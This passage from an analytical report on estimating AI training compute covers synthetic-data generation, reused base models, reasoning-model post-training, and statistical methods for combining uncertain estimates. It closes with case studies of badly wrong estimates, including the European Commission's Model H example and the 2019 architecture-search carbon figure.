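| 4 times | 3.3% | 10% | 44% |
| 4 times | 50% | 50% | 133% |

The fourth row is the example from the first section. Generating synthetic data takes compute comparable to pre-training when the generator is several times larger than the new model and the developer either trains heavily on its text or discards most of it. A small generator uses little compute even if it produces half the training data.

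Olmo 3 shows how much compute an outsider can miss. The Allen Institute spent about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer generating data for post-training and filtering problems for reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this work caused 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all of Olmo 3's final training runs. They count each half of Frontier's two-part AMD chips as a separate chip, with a peak speed of about 190 trillion FLOP/s. At 2–20% utilization, this work took 7 × 10²² to 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is at least 14 times as much as the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning, though the data served the whole Olmo 3 family.

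Outsiders seldom know the inputs needed to estimate how much compute a closed model's developer used to generate synthetic data. Reporting this estimate separately, with its assumptions, is better than adding a guess to the main estimate.

### Models built on an earlier base

Developers often turn one pre-trained model into several releases. Each release's training compute includes all of its base's compute, because the release wouldn't exist without it. But an estimator who adds up a family should count the base only once. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter reasoning and instruction-following versions share a base that took 1.12 million chip-hours to train, and their separate post-training took 96,561 and 7,128 chip-hours respectively. The base and both rounds of post-training took 1.22 million chip-hours in all. Adding the two models' totals would count the base twice and give 2.35 million.

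Only training that led to the released parameters belongs in the total. If OpenAI trained o3 from GPT-4o rather than from o1, o1's reinforcement learning doesn't count toward o3's total.

Published totals can also leave out the compute used to train the base model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours, 763 of them for reinforcement learning. The list begins with a short warm-up and continued pre-training (further training of an existing model), so it doesn't cover that model's original training. It also leaves out the compute used to translate training data.

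To judge whether a closed release has a new base, observers compare it with earlier models:

- An unchanged knowledge cut-off suggests the same base. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all have cut-offs in late 2023. A later cut-off is weaker evidence of a new base, because a developer can add recent text through continued pre-training.
- A large change in speed or price may mean a different size, and therefore a new base, but new chips or a new profit margin can have the same effect.
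- A jump in factual recall suggests a larger model or new data. Better scores in mathematics or programming show little, since reinforcement learning can produce them without a new base.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Epoch AI also presumes that o1 and the December 2024 preview of o3 came from GPT-4o. OpenAI has not disclosed which base models it used for these systems, so SemiAnalysis' claim about GPT-5 is best treated as a well-informed leak.

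A release built on an old base model can still involve a lot of new training. For updates to GPT-4o, such as its image generator, Epoch AI allows for additional training compute of anywhere from 1% to 100% of the original model's.

### OpenAI's first reasoning models

Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's first reasoning models, including o1, added 1–30% to the compute used for the base model. If GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total for o1 is between 3.8 and 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Although the estimate of reinforcement learning compute spans a factor of 30, the total varies by less than a third.

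o3 is harder to bound. At its launch, OpenAI showed a chart on which o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1, without explaining what the axis measured. Epoch AI argues that it must be reinforcement learning alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little training in total could hardly have done that.

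On this reading, if o1's reinforcement learning took 3% of GPT-4o's compute, o3's took 30%. If o1's took 30%, o3's took three times GPT-4o's compute, for a combined total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower figures seem more likely, because Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3, that spending on reinforcement learning was still small at every company.

### GPT-5

By GPT-5's release in August 2025, estimators could no longer treat reinforcement learning as a small addition to pre-training. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-5's reinforcement learning took 10–200% as much compute as its pre-training. Its median estimate for the model's total training compute is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it thinks the total was probably under 10²⁶.

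At the geometric middle of that range, 45%, a total of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training. This is close to the benchmark-based figure for GPT-4o, so SemiAnalysis's claim about GPT-5's base model would hardly change Epoch AI's median. The table shows GPT-5's total training compute if GPT-4o was the base, using the central figure for GPT-4o and the ends of Epoch AI's 80% range.

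| GPT-4o's compute (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning adds 10% | Adds 45% | Adds 100% | Adds 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

These totals leave out any continued pre-training, which would raise them.

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 mainly by considering OpenAI's incentives. Post-training offered better returns than more pre-training, but applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required many more experiments and training problems. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

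The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 took. Under the benchmark-based estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 took more if reinforcement learning added more than about 68% to a base of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, every total in the table is lower.

For a closed reasoning model from 2026, 10–200% of pre-training compute is still a reasonable range for this stage if there is no better evidence, though Beam and xAI's remarks about Grok 4 make the upper half more likely. An estimator would multiply the pre-training compute by 1.1 to 3, with a central value of about 1.8. If the parameters and tokens in an operation count are guessed, this raises its uncertainty only slightly, from a factor of about 6 to 6.4. Leaving the stage out would lower the central estimate by almost half.

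## Combining estimates and stating the uncertainty

Every method of estimating training compute multiplies uncertain numbers, so the errors multiply too. An estimator who guesses twice the true number of chips and 1.5 times the true utilization gets a result three times too high. On a log scale the errors add, which makes them easier to handle, and an estimate three times too high is as far off as one three times too low.

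The ordinary average of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP is about 5 × 10²⁵, which the lower estimate barely affects. Averaging the logarithms gives 10²⁵, a factor of 10 from each estimate. This method gives the geometric mean, which is also the natural middle of a range such as 40,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Errors within one estimate

Independent errors seldom all point the same way, so they partly cancel. If the inputs have error factors F₁, F₂ and so on, the error factor F of their product is:

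log F = √((log F₁)² + (log F₂)² + …)

All the ranges have to cover the same probability. Epoch AI gives 80% ranges for GPT-4.5's number of chips and training days, but it describes 30–50% utilization only as typical, so treating that as an 80% range too is an assumption.

| Input | Low | High | Middle | Error factor | Share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | 1.58 | 57% |
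| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 | 1.35 | 25% |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 39% | 1.29 | 18% |

The middle values give:

63,000 × 122 × 86,400 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.39 = 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The combined error factor is 1.83, so the 80% range is 1.4 to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together instead gives 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the inputs are independent, that range would contain the true value about 97% of the time, so it is too wide to present as an 80% range.

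The last column of the table shows where better evidence would help most. Learning the exact number of chips would reduce the error factor from 1.83 to 1.49, while learning the exact utilization would reduce it only to 1.73.

But the inputs may not be independent. A company with more chips can finish the same training sooner, so a high chip count may go with a short run, and the errors would then cancel more than the formula assumes. If two inputs have correlation ρ, the sum under the root gains the term 2ρ × log F₁ × log F₂. For GPT-4.5, a correlation of −0.5 between chips and days would lower the error factor to 1.6, and a correlation of +0.5 would raise it to 2.0.

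The formula also can't correct for a range that is too high or too low. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, which may have lowered utilization. With the 15–50% utilization range suggested earlier for 2026 models, the central estimate falls to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

#### Simulation

Alternatively, a computer can draw a random value for each input from its range, calculate the result, and repeat this many thousands of times. The median of the results is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% range. A common choice for the inputs is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. For a plain product of independent log-normal inputs, simulation gives the same answer as the formula.

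Simulation is more useful when the calculation includes a sum, such as pre-training plus reinforcement learning. Cottier and colleagues used log-normal distributions to estimate what AI researchers earn. They took 90% ranges of $140,000 to $160,000 for base salary and $35,000 to $490,000 for shares, then added taxes and benefits. The total had a range of $210,000 to $690,000 and a median of $330,000. The median was lower than the geometric mean of the range's endpoints, $380,000, because a sum of log-normal quantities isn't itself log-normal.

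Simulation can also handle hard limits and either-or questions. If there is a 60% chance that a second building was open during a training run, the program can include that building's chips in 60% of its draws. A single smooth range for the chip count would assign too much probability to values between the two cases.

### Weighting several estimates

Two more estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute assume a tenfold increase over an earlier model. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it commented that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a newsletter article, takes this to mean that the model may have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, which would be 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the remark is about a general pattern, with no multiple given for GPT-4.5 and no earlier model given for comparison. GPT-4 is the more natural baseline, because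 OpenAI previously increased compute a hundredfold between whole versions, which would make half a version a tenfold step. That gives 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The other figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is Epoch AI's estimate imputed from benchmark scores, and it was still in Epoch AI's list of large models in late November 2026. Epoch AI's spending study instead uses the number of chips and days, because there is more evidence for them than for the FLOP. The study never converts them to FLOP, so the two results, which differ by a factor of 4, do not appear side by side.

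A more certain estimate should count for more. The usual method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

1. Convert each range to a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. Divide log F by 1.28 for an 80% range, or by 1.645 for a 90% range.
2. Give each estimate a weight of 1 / (standard deviation)².
3. Average the logarithms of the estimates using these weights.
4. The standard deviation of the result is 1 / √(sum of the weights).

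The hardware estimate has an error factor of 1.83 at 80% confidence, which widens to 2.2 at 90%. The estimate from the relative claim has an error factor of 3.0, which combines a factor of about 2.3 for the uncertainty in GPT-4's compute with a factor of perhaps 2 for the vagueness of "an order of magnitude". The estimate from benchmark imputation has an error factor of 5.

| Route to GPT-4.5 | Estimate (FLOP) | Error factor, 90% | Standard deviation (log₁₀) | Weight |
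|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and time | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 | 0.21 | 57% |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 | 0.29 | 29% |
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 | 0.42 | 13% |
| Combined | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 | 0.16 | |

#### What to do with the low figure

The benchmark estimate's error range is so wide that the disagreement isn't surprising, even though the estimate looks like an outlier. If the error ranges are right, the benchmark and hardware estimates would differ by a factor of 4 or more about one time in five, so the gap alone is no reason to drop the lower one.

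Imputing a model's training compute from its performance gives too low a figure if the model performs unusually poorly for its compute, as GPT-4.5 probably did. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a version of Claude Sonnet.

GPT-4.5's price is also hard to reconcile with a training run that used only 1.7 times GPT-4o's compute, even if a high margin explains part of the price. Lockwood calculates that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. If GPT-4.5 had ten times as many active parameters as GPT-4o, and took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10²⁵, OpenAI would have trained it on only a sixth as many tokens. Yet the newsletter article describes GPT-4.5 as trained on more data than GPT-4o.

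Leaving out the benchmark estimate raises the combined figure to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an error factor of 1.9. This makes little difference because the low benchmark figure already had a small weight. An unweighted geometric mean of all three estimates would have been 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI's remarks about GPT-4.5's cost can also be converted into compute. Its article on GPT-5 uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, and a footnote puts the model's cost slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, $200 million would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million would buy 3.6 × 10²⁶, while 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only $90 million. Unless the article's figures have some other origin, they are not a fourth independent estimate, because Epoch AI's spending study calculated GPT-4.5's cost from the same chips and days as the hardware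 estimate.

A reasonable overall estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 5 × 10²⁶. This range is wider than the formula's because the formula assumes the input ranges are correct, and they could be wrong. Epoch AI's chip count conflicts with its own timeline of the Goodyear site, and OpenAI may not have meant a tenfold increase.

#### When estimates contradict each other

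Inverse-variance weighting can give far too confident results. Suppose one estimate is 10²⁵ FLOP and another is 10²⁶, each supposedly within a factor of 2. The method gives 3.2 × 10²⁵ with an error factor of 1.6, so its 90% range contains neither estimate. At least one estimate must be wrong by more than its stated error.

A standard correction in physics widens the result until the disagreement between estimates is no longer surprising. It divides each estimate's distance from the combined value by that estimate's standard deviation, both on the logarithmic scale, and squares the result. It then adds up the squares, divides by the number of estimates minus one, and takes the square root. If the answer is above 1, it multiplies the combined standard deviation by that number. In this example the multiplier is 3.9, and the range becomes 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For the three GPT-4.5 estimates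 the answer is below 1, so their disagreement is no reason to widen the range.

When estimates disagree, finding the faulty input is better than widening the uncertainty range, which is only a fallback. A twofold gap often comes from mixing up a chip's 8-bit and 16-bit peak speeds, and a gap of tenfold or more often comes from using a model's total parameter count instead of its active count.

### GPT-4 and shared sources

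Weighting assumes that the estimates are independent, and GPT-4 shows how easily that assumption fails. OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor its training hardware, but detailed figures for both have circulated since 2023. One set gives about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other gives 25,000 A100s running for some 95 days at about 34% utilization:

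25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The two methods use different inputs and their results agree to within 1%, but both sets of inputs trace back to a SemiAnalysis article about GPT-4's architecture and infrastructure. The agreement is therefore weaker support for the estimate than it would be if the inputs came from independent sources, because if the article's informants were wrong about the model, both sets of figures could be wrong.

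The hardware calculation also agrees suspiciously well with the operation count. Circulated copies of the leak give a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a training time of 90 to 100 days and a utilization of 32–36%. Dividing that total by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed gives a utilization of 32% for 100 days and 35% for 90. Someone probably calculated the leaked utilization from the operation count. If so, the hardware calculation only reproduces that count.

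A search for more estimates of GPT-4's compute turns up several that look like further support:

| Estimate of GPT-4's compute | FLOP | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | The leak |
| Chips, days and leaked utilization | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | The leak |
| Epoch AI's database | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Second-hand reports of chips and time |
| geohot | 3 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 A100s for about 90 days |
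| Inflection AI's "40%" | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | An unknown figure for GPT-4 |
| Growth since GPT-3 | 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ | The trend in other models |

In *A Really Big Computer*, the programmer geohot (2023) gives no source for these figures, but the chip count and training time match the leak. His higher total would require 49% utilization. An estimator who treated his total as a separate estimate would be counting the leak again with a different assumption about utilization.

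In its notes on GPT-4 in the table *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI acknowledges that the reported token count comes second-hand from outlets such as SemiAnalysis and that OpenAI hasn't verified it. Publications have repeated the number for three years without confirming it. Lee used Epoch AI's database estimate in December 2025, and Transformer's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for a GPT-5 that followed the old trend also depends on an estimate for GPT-4.

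The growth trend is the most independent check in the table, though a weak one. Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumed that the compute of the largest models grew fourfold or fivefold each year. That gives 1 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch AI derived these growth rates partly from data that included GPT-4. If it had used only models from before GPT-3, it would have considered rates between threefold and sevenfold, which give between 6 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The check rules out a very large error in the leak but can't distinguish 1 × 10²⁵ from 4 × 10²⁵.

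#### How much a second estimate is worth

For two equally uncertain estimates with correlation ρ, the error factor F of each one shrinks to:

log F combined = log F × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If each estimate is within a factor of 3, a second one improves the result as follows:

| Correlation between the errors | Combined error factor |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 (same source) | 3.0 |

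An estimator can look for shared sources by listing the inputs to each estimate and tracing every input to where it first appeared, even though nobody can measure the correlation between two leaks. Estimates that share a decisive input should count as one. For GPT-4, that leaves one estimate based on the leak, with the trend and Inflection AI's remark as loose checks. Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP remains the best central figure, and its 90% range of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ seems about right for a detailed but unconfirmed leak.

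### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Epoch AI's figure of 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines estimates from two quite different methods. One compares the model's benchmark scores with those of other models. The other starts from what Epoch AI, in its notes, calls "guesstimates" of the hardware. Google disclosed only that it had used a "large fleet" of TPU v4 chips, as Data Center Dynamics reported, so Epoch AI had to take the chip count, which its table lists as 57,000, from elsewhere.

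At the TPU v4's peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilization, 57,000 chips perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. Reaching 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about three months. Six months at 60% utilization would give 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the length of the run affects the estimate more than any other input.

Epoch AI's own hardware calculation gave about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Epoch AI weighted the hardware and benchmark estimates equally on a logarithmic scale, the benchmark estimate must have been about 4 × 10²⁵. According to a reader of the published notebook, its text gives a training time of three to six months, but its code uses one to six. Using the range in the text would raise the hardware estimate to about 10²⁶ and, with equal weights, the combined estimate to about 6.5 × 10²⁵.

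Agreement between the hardware and benchmark estimates is stronger evidence here than for GPT-4, because an error in the number of TPUs doesn't affect the benchmark scores. Combining the two estimates also reduces the effect of an error in either one. If the reader is right about the training time, the hardware estimate was off by a factor of 1.7, but the combined estimate by only 1.3.

In 2023, SemiAnalysis forecast that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold before the end of the year, which suggests a higher figure of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast was about the pace of Google's work, not a measured training run, so it should count for little against the other two methods. Still, the forecast and the doubt about the training time both make the upper half of the range for Gemini 1.0 Ultra somewhat more plausible.

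### Ways of stating confidence

#### Epoch AI's labels

Epoch AI labels the compute estimates in its database Confident (within a factor of 3), Likely (within a factor of 10) or Speculative (within a factor of 31). These ranges correspond to about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. The labels help sort thousands of models but can mislead about an individual model.

The database labels its compute estimate for GPT-4 "Speculative". Taken literally, that label means a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the entry's notes give a narrower range, with a lower bound about 13 times higher and an upper bound about 13 times lower. When an entry has its own range, that is the one to use.

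Labels can also differ between Epoch AI's publications. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP uses another set of labels and rates the estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro as high-precision. *Compute-intensive models* rates it as Speculative, because the reports of the model's parameter count and amount of data are both uncertain. The second rating is easier to defend, because the 6ND rule multiplies these two numbers and the result is therefore uncertain too.

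#### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission expects much more accuracy from developers, who have their own training logs. They may use any method, as long as they judge the estimate to be accurate to within 30%. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows the 30% margin partly because developers may have to estimate a model's compute before training is complete.

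The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so the true value can lie between 0.7 and 1.3 times that figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold. If the reported figure is between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model could be on either side of the threshold. The guidelines give no probability for the margin, so it isn't comparable with a 90% range.

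Outsiders should not claim this accuracy. Even if they knew the exact chips and training time, a utilization range of 30–50% would put the result anywhere from 23% below its central value to 29% above it, leaving little of the margin for other errors.

#### The probability of crossing a threshold

For a legal or policy question, the most useful statement is often the probability that a model took more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 is enough to calculate one:

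1. The geometric middle of 8.2 × 10²⁴ and 4.4 × 10²⁵ is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. The ends of the range are a factor of 2.3 from the middle. The standard deviation is log 2.3 / 1.645 = 0.22.
3. The middle is 1.9 times the threshold of 10²⁵. The distance is log 1.9 = 0.28, or 1.26 standard deviations.
4. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies above a point 1.26 standard deviations below the middle.

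There is therefore about a 90% chance that GPT-4's training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Labeling the estimate Speculative instead would lower this to 64%, even with the same evidence. The table gives the probability for other cases.

| Central estimate | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| Equal to the threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
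| Twice the threshold | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5 times the threshold | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 10 times the threshold | Over 99% | 95% | 86% |

A very uncertain estimate is weak evidence of whether a model is above or below a nearby threshold. This also affects counts of large models. Besides the 33 models it lists as above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI identified 22 that it believes are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. Adding up each model's probability of exceeding the threshold, for all 55, would give a better expected count than counting only the 33. If the first group averaged 85% and the second 15%, for instance, the expected number would be 31.

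The probability that a model exceeds a legal threshold has to use that threshold's definition of compute. The 90% probability for GPT-4 covers only the training run. The EU also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so the probability that GPT-4 exceeds the EU threshold is at least 90%.

For GPT-4.5, the overall range of 0.8 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives an 89% chance that training compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, while the benchmark estimate alone gives 32%. Anyone who quotes such a probability should name the estimates behind it, because two careful people can start from different rows of Epoch AI's data and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

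## Estimates that later proved badly wrong

Several of the worst known errors happened because an estimator misunderstood what an input described. The ranges in the previous section allow for uncertain inputs, but not for this kind of mistake.

An estimate counts as wrong here if it contradicts facts that the developer later published or that were already public. Disagreement between two outside estimates is weaker evidence of error. For example, Epoch AI's benchmark-based figure for GPT-4.5 is about a quarter of the hardware-based estimate, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows which is closer.

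### Model H

The European Commission ends its guidelines with eight worked examples, called Models A to H, each with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It uses them to justify a second threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which it generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose. Model H, a language model with one billion parameters, has the highest figure of the eight. Its developer reported 370,000 H100-hours, and the Commission assumed 50% utilization:

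370,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The guidelines print this as 6.5 × 10²³. They don't name the model, but it is almost certainly Llama 3.2 1B. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card, gives the same number of hours on the same version of the chip. It also gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.23 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) = 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

The Commission's figure of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP is ten times too high. Meta released the model ten months before the guidelines came out, so people could find the error without waiting for a disclosure. A model of this size would have to train on 88 trillion tokens to use that much compute. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* gives 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP for LFM-2.5, a model of similar size whose developer used three times as many tokens as Meta.

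#### Could the teacher models explain it?

Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B partly by distillation, using the output scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to run those larger models, which might account for the missing operations.

Adding the compute used to generate the teachers' scores does not bring the total for the 1B model up to the Commission's figure. The model card lists that time separately, at 86,000 chip-hours for the whole Llama 3.2 text family, which is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilization. Assigning all of it to the 1B model brings the total to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the Commission's figure. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, the total would be only 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

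The card might separate the two kinds of work imperfectly, but the 370,000 hours could not have included running both teachers on all 9 trillion tokens. That would take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the chips could do in that time at peak speed. Running only the 8B teacher would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which together with the training itself comes to 16% utilization.

Attention doesn't explain the discrepancy either. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, so with sequences of 8,192 tokens attention adds about 22%. Even if Meta had used sequences of 131,072 tokens throughout, which is very unlikely, the total would be 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP, under half of the Commission's figure.

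#### Low utilization

That leaves utilization. The operation count implies 5%, a tenth of what the Commission assumed. This looks less strange beside Meta's other models:

| Model | Utilization implied by the 6ND rule |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% |

The figure falls steadily with model size. Comparing the two Llama 3.2 models may explain why. The larger one has 2 billion more parameters, but Meta reports only 90,000 more chip-hours for it. Training the extra parameters on 9 trillion tokens takes 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so those additional hours imply an ordinary utilization of 33%. At that utilization, about 315,000 hours in each run went on something that didn't depend on the model's size. Chips may have sat idle until data or the teachers' scores arrived, or Meta may have counted other work. This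 is a guess, because two models aren't enough to test whether the extra hours were the same in each run, but it would explain why chip-hours are most misleading for the smallest model.

Restarts alone probably can't account for so many hours. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the training emissions of 5,227 popular open models, multiplies the ideal training time by a factor for restarts, debugging and warm-up. Llama 3.2 1B would have needed about 47,000 chip-hours at 40% utilization, so this factor would have to be about 8 to explain the total. For Beam, lost time multiplied the hours by only about 1.6.

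#### What the error changes

By the operation count, Model H is the smallest of the Commission's eight examples rather than the largest, and it falls below the 10²³ FLOP threshold it was meant to support. This barely weakens the case for the threshold, because the median of the eight falls only from 1.55 to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The greater danger is that a developer of a small model will copy the method, which produced a tenfold error in the Commission's own example even though the Commission asks for accuracy within 30%.

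The Commission's total is nearly right if it is taken to include the training of the larger model from which Meta made the 1B model. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B, removing some of its parameters, and then trained what remained. Adding the 8B model's 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, as one would for any model built on an earlier base, gives 7.9 × 10²³. The guidelines also require developers to include this earlier compute for reused parameters when checking the 10²⁵ threshold. But the 8B model's training used separate chip-hours, so the similar totals are a coincidence.

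### The 2019 estimate for architecture search

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) contains a famous estimate of the carbon emissions of AI. Google had developed the Evolved Transformer using architecture search, in which a program trains thousands of candidate networks to find a better design. The paper estimated that this search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average car, including its fuel.

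Google researchers led by David Patterson, some of whom had run the search, replied in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). They put the emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the earlier estimate.

Google had published the number of training steps, 979 million, but the details of each step were scattered through the paper. Strubell and colleagues assumed that every step used the large version of the Transformer and a batch of 32,768 tokens. Google had actually searched with the small version and batches of 4,096 tokens, to save money, and scaled up only the best designs afterwards. The rest of the gap comes from hardware and electricity:

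| Assumption in the 2019 estimate | Factor by which it raised emissions |
|---|---|
| Large model instead of small | 2.3 |
| Batch eight times too large | 8 |
| Nvidia P100 chips instead of Google's TPU v2 | 3.3 |
| Average data center instead of Google's | 1.4 |
| Average US electricity instead of Google's local supply | About 1 |

The factors in the first two rows, which concern compute, multiply to 18.7 and make up about two thirds of the error on a logarithmic scale. The other rows would have affected an estimate of emissions even if the operation count had been perfect. Strubell and colleagues had stated that they were modelling P100s and average US electricity, so only the first two rows reflect a misunderstanding of what Google did.

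The overestimate was a factor of 18.7 in chip time and a slightly different factor in FLOP. The small model has 65 million parameters and the large one 213 million, so the 6ND rule gives 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP for the search as Google ran it and 4.1 × 10²² under the 2019 assumptions, a ratio of 26. The Google team calculated 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP from the chips' measured speed, which would make the overestimate a factor of 14.

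#### The warning in the same table

Strubell and colleagues listed a nearly correct figure, 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2, alongside their 274,120 hours on sets of eight P100s. They calculated the TPU figure from Google's statement that the small model took 10 hours to train for 300,000 steps. The Google team later gave 32,633 hours.

Running eight P100s for 274,120 hours takes 2.2 million chip-hours, 67 times the TPU figure. According to the Google team, a TPU v2 was only about 3.6 times as fast as a P100 at this work, so the two rows could not describe the same search. Comparing the rows would have exposed the mistake. Strubell and colleagues based their emissions estimate on the P100 row because they had no public figure for the TPU's power use.

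Google's number of hours isn't independent confirmation, because the team may also have calculated it from the published paper. Dividing 979 million steps by 300,000 and multiplying by 10 hours gives exactly 32,633. Google's inside information was the chips' measured speed and power use, and the location of the data center. *Primer* (2021), a later Google paper on architecture search, scales its own emissions estimate from the same 1,360 chip-days, so it isn't an independent check either.

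#### How the figure grew in retelling

Some readers mistook the emissions of the whole search for those of training one language model. Strubell and colleagues' table lists 192 pounds for a single training run of the large Transformer, about 3,300 times less than the search. At Google's efficiency, one run would have produced only about 3 kilograms, so the misread figure was nearly 90,000 times too high. This error is probably the basis for the statement in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) that published estimates had been 100 to 100,000 times too high. The paper also quotes a forecast, based on such estimates, that training one future model would cost $100 billion.

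Outside estimates are much more accurate when their inputs describe the right training run. The 2021 paper compared two public carbon calculators with Google's measurements and OpenAI's figures. One calculator's estimates were 0.53 to 1.64 times the reference values, and the other's were 0.91 to 2.42 times. The paper also lists the chips used, training days and measured speeds for six projects, including GPT-3. Assuming 40% utilization for all six would have produced compute estimates within a factor of about 2.

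### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 without saying how much compute the reinforcement learning had taken. Epoch AI estimated that it took about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

In September 2025, DeepSeek published the hours in the supplement to a paper in *Nature*:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
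| R1-Zero, the experimental version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
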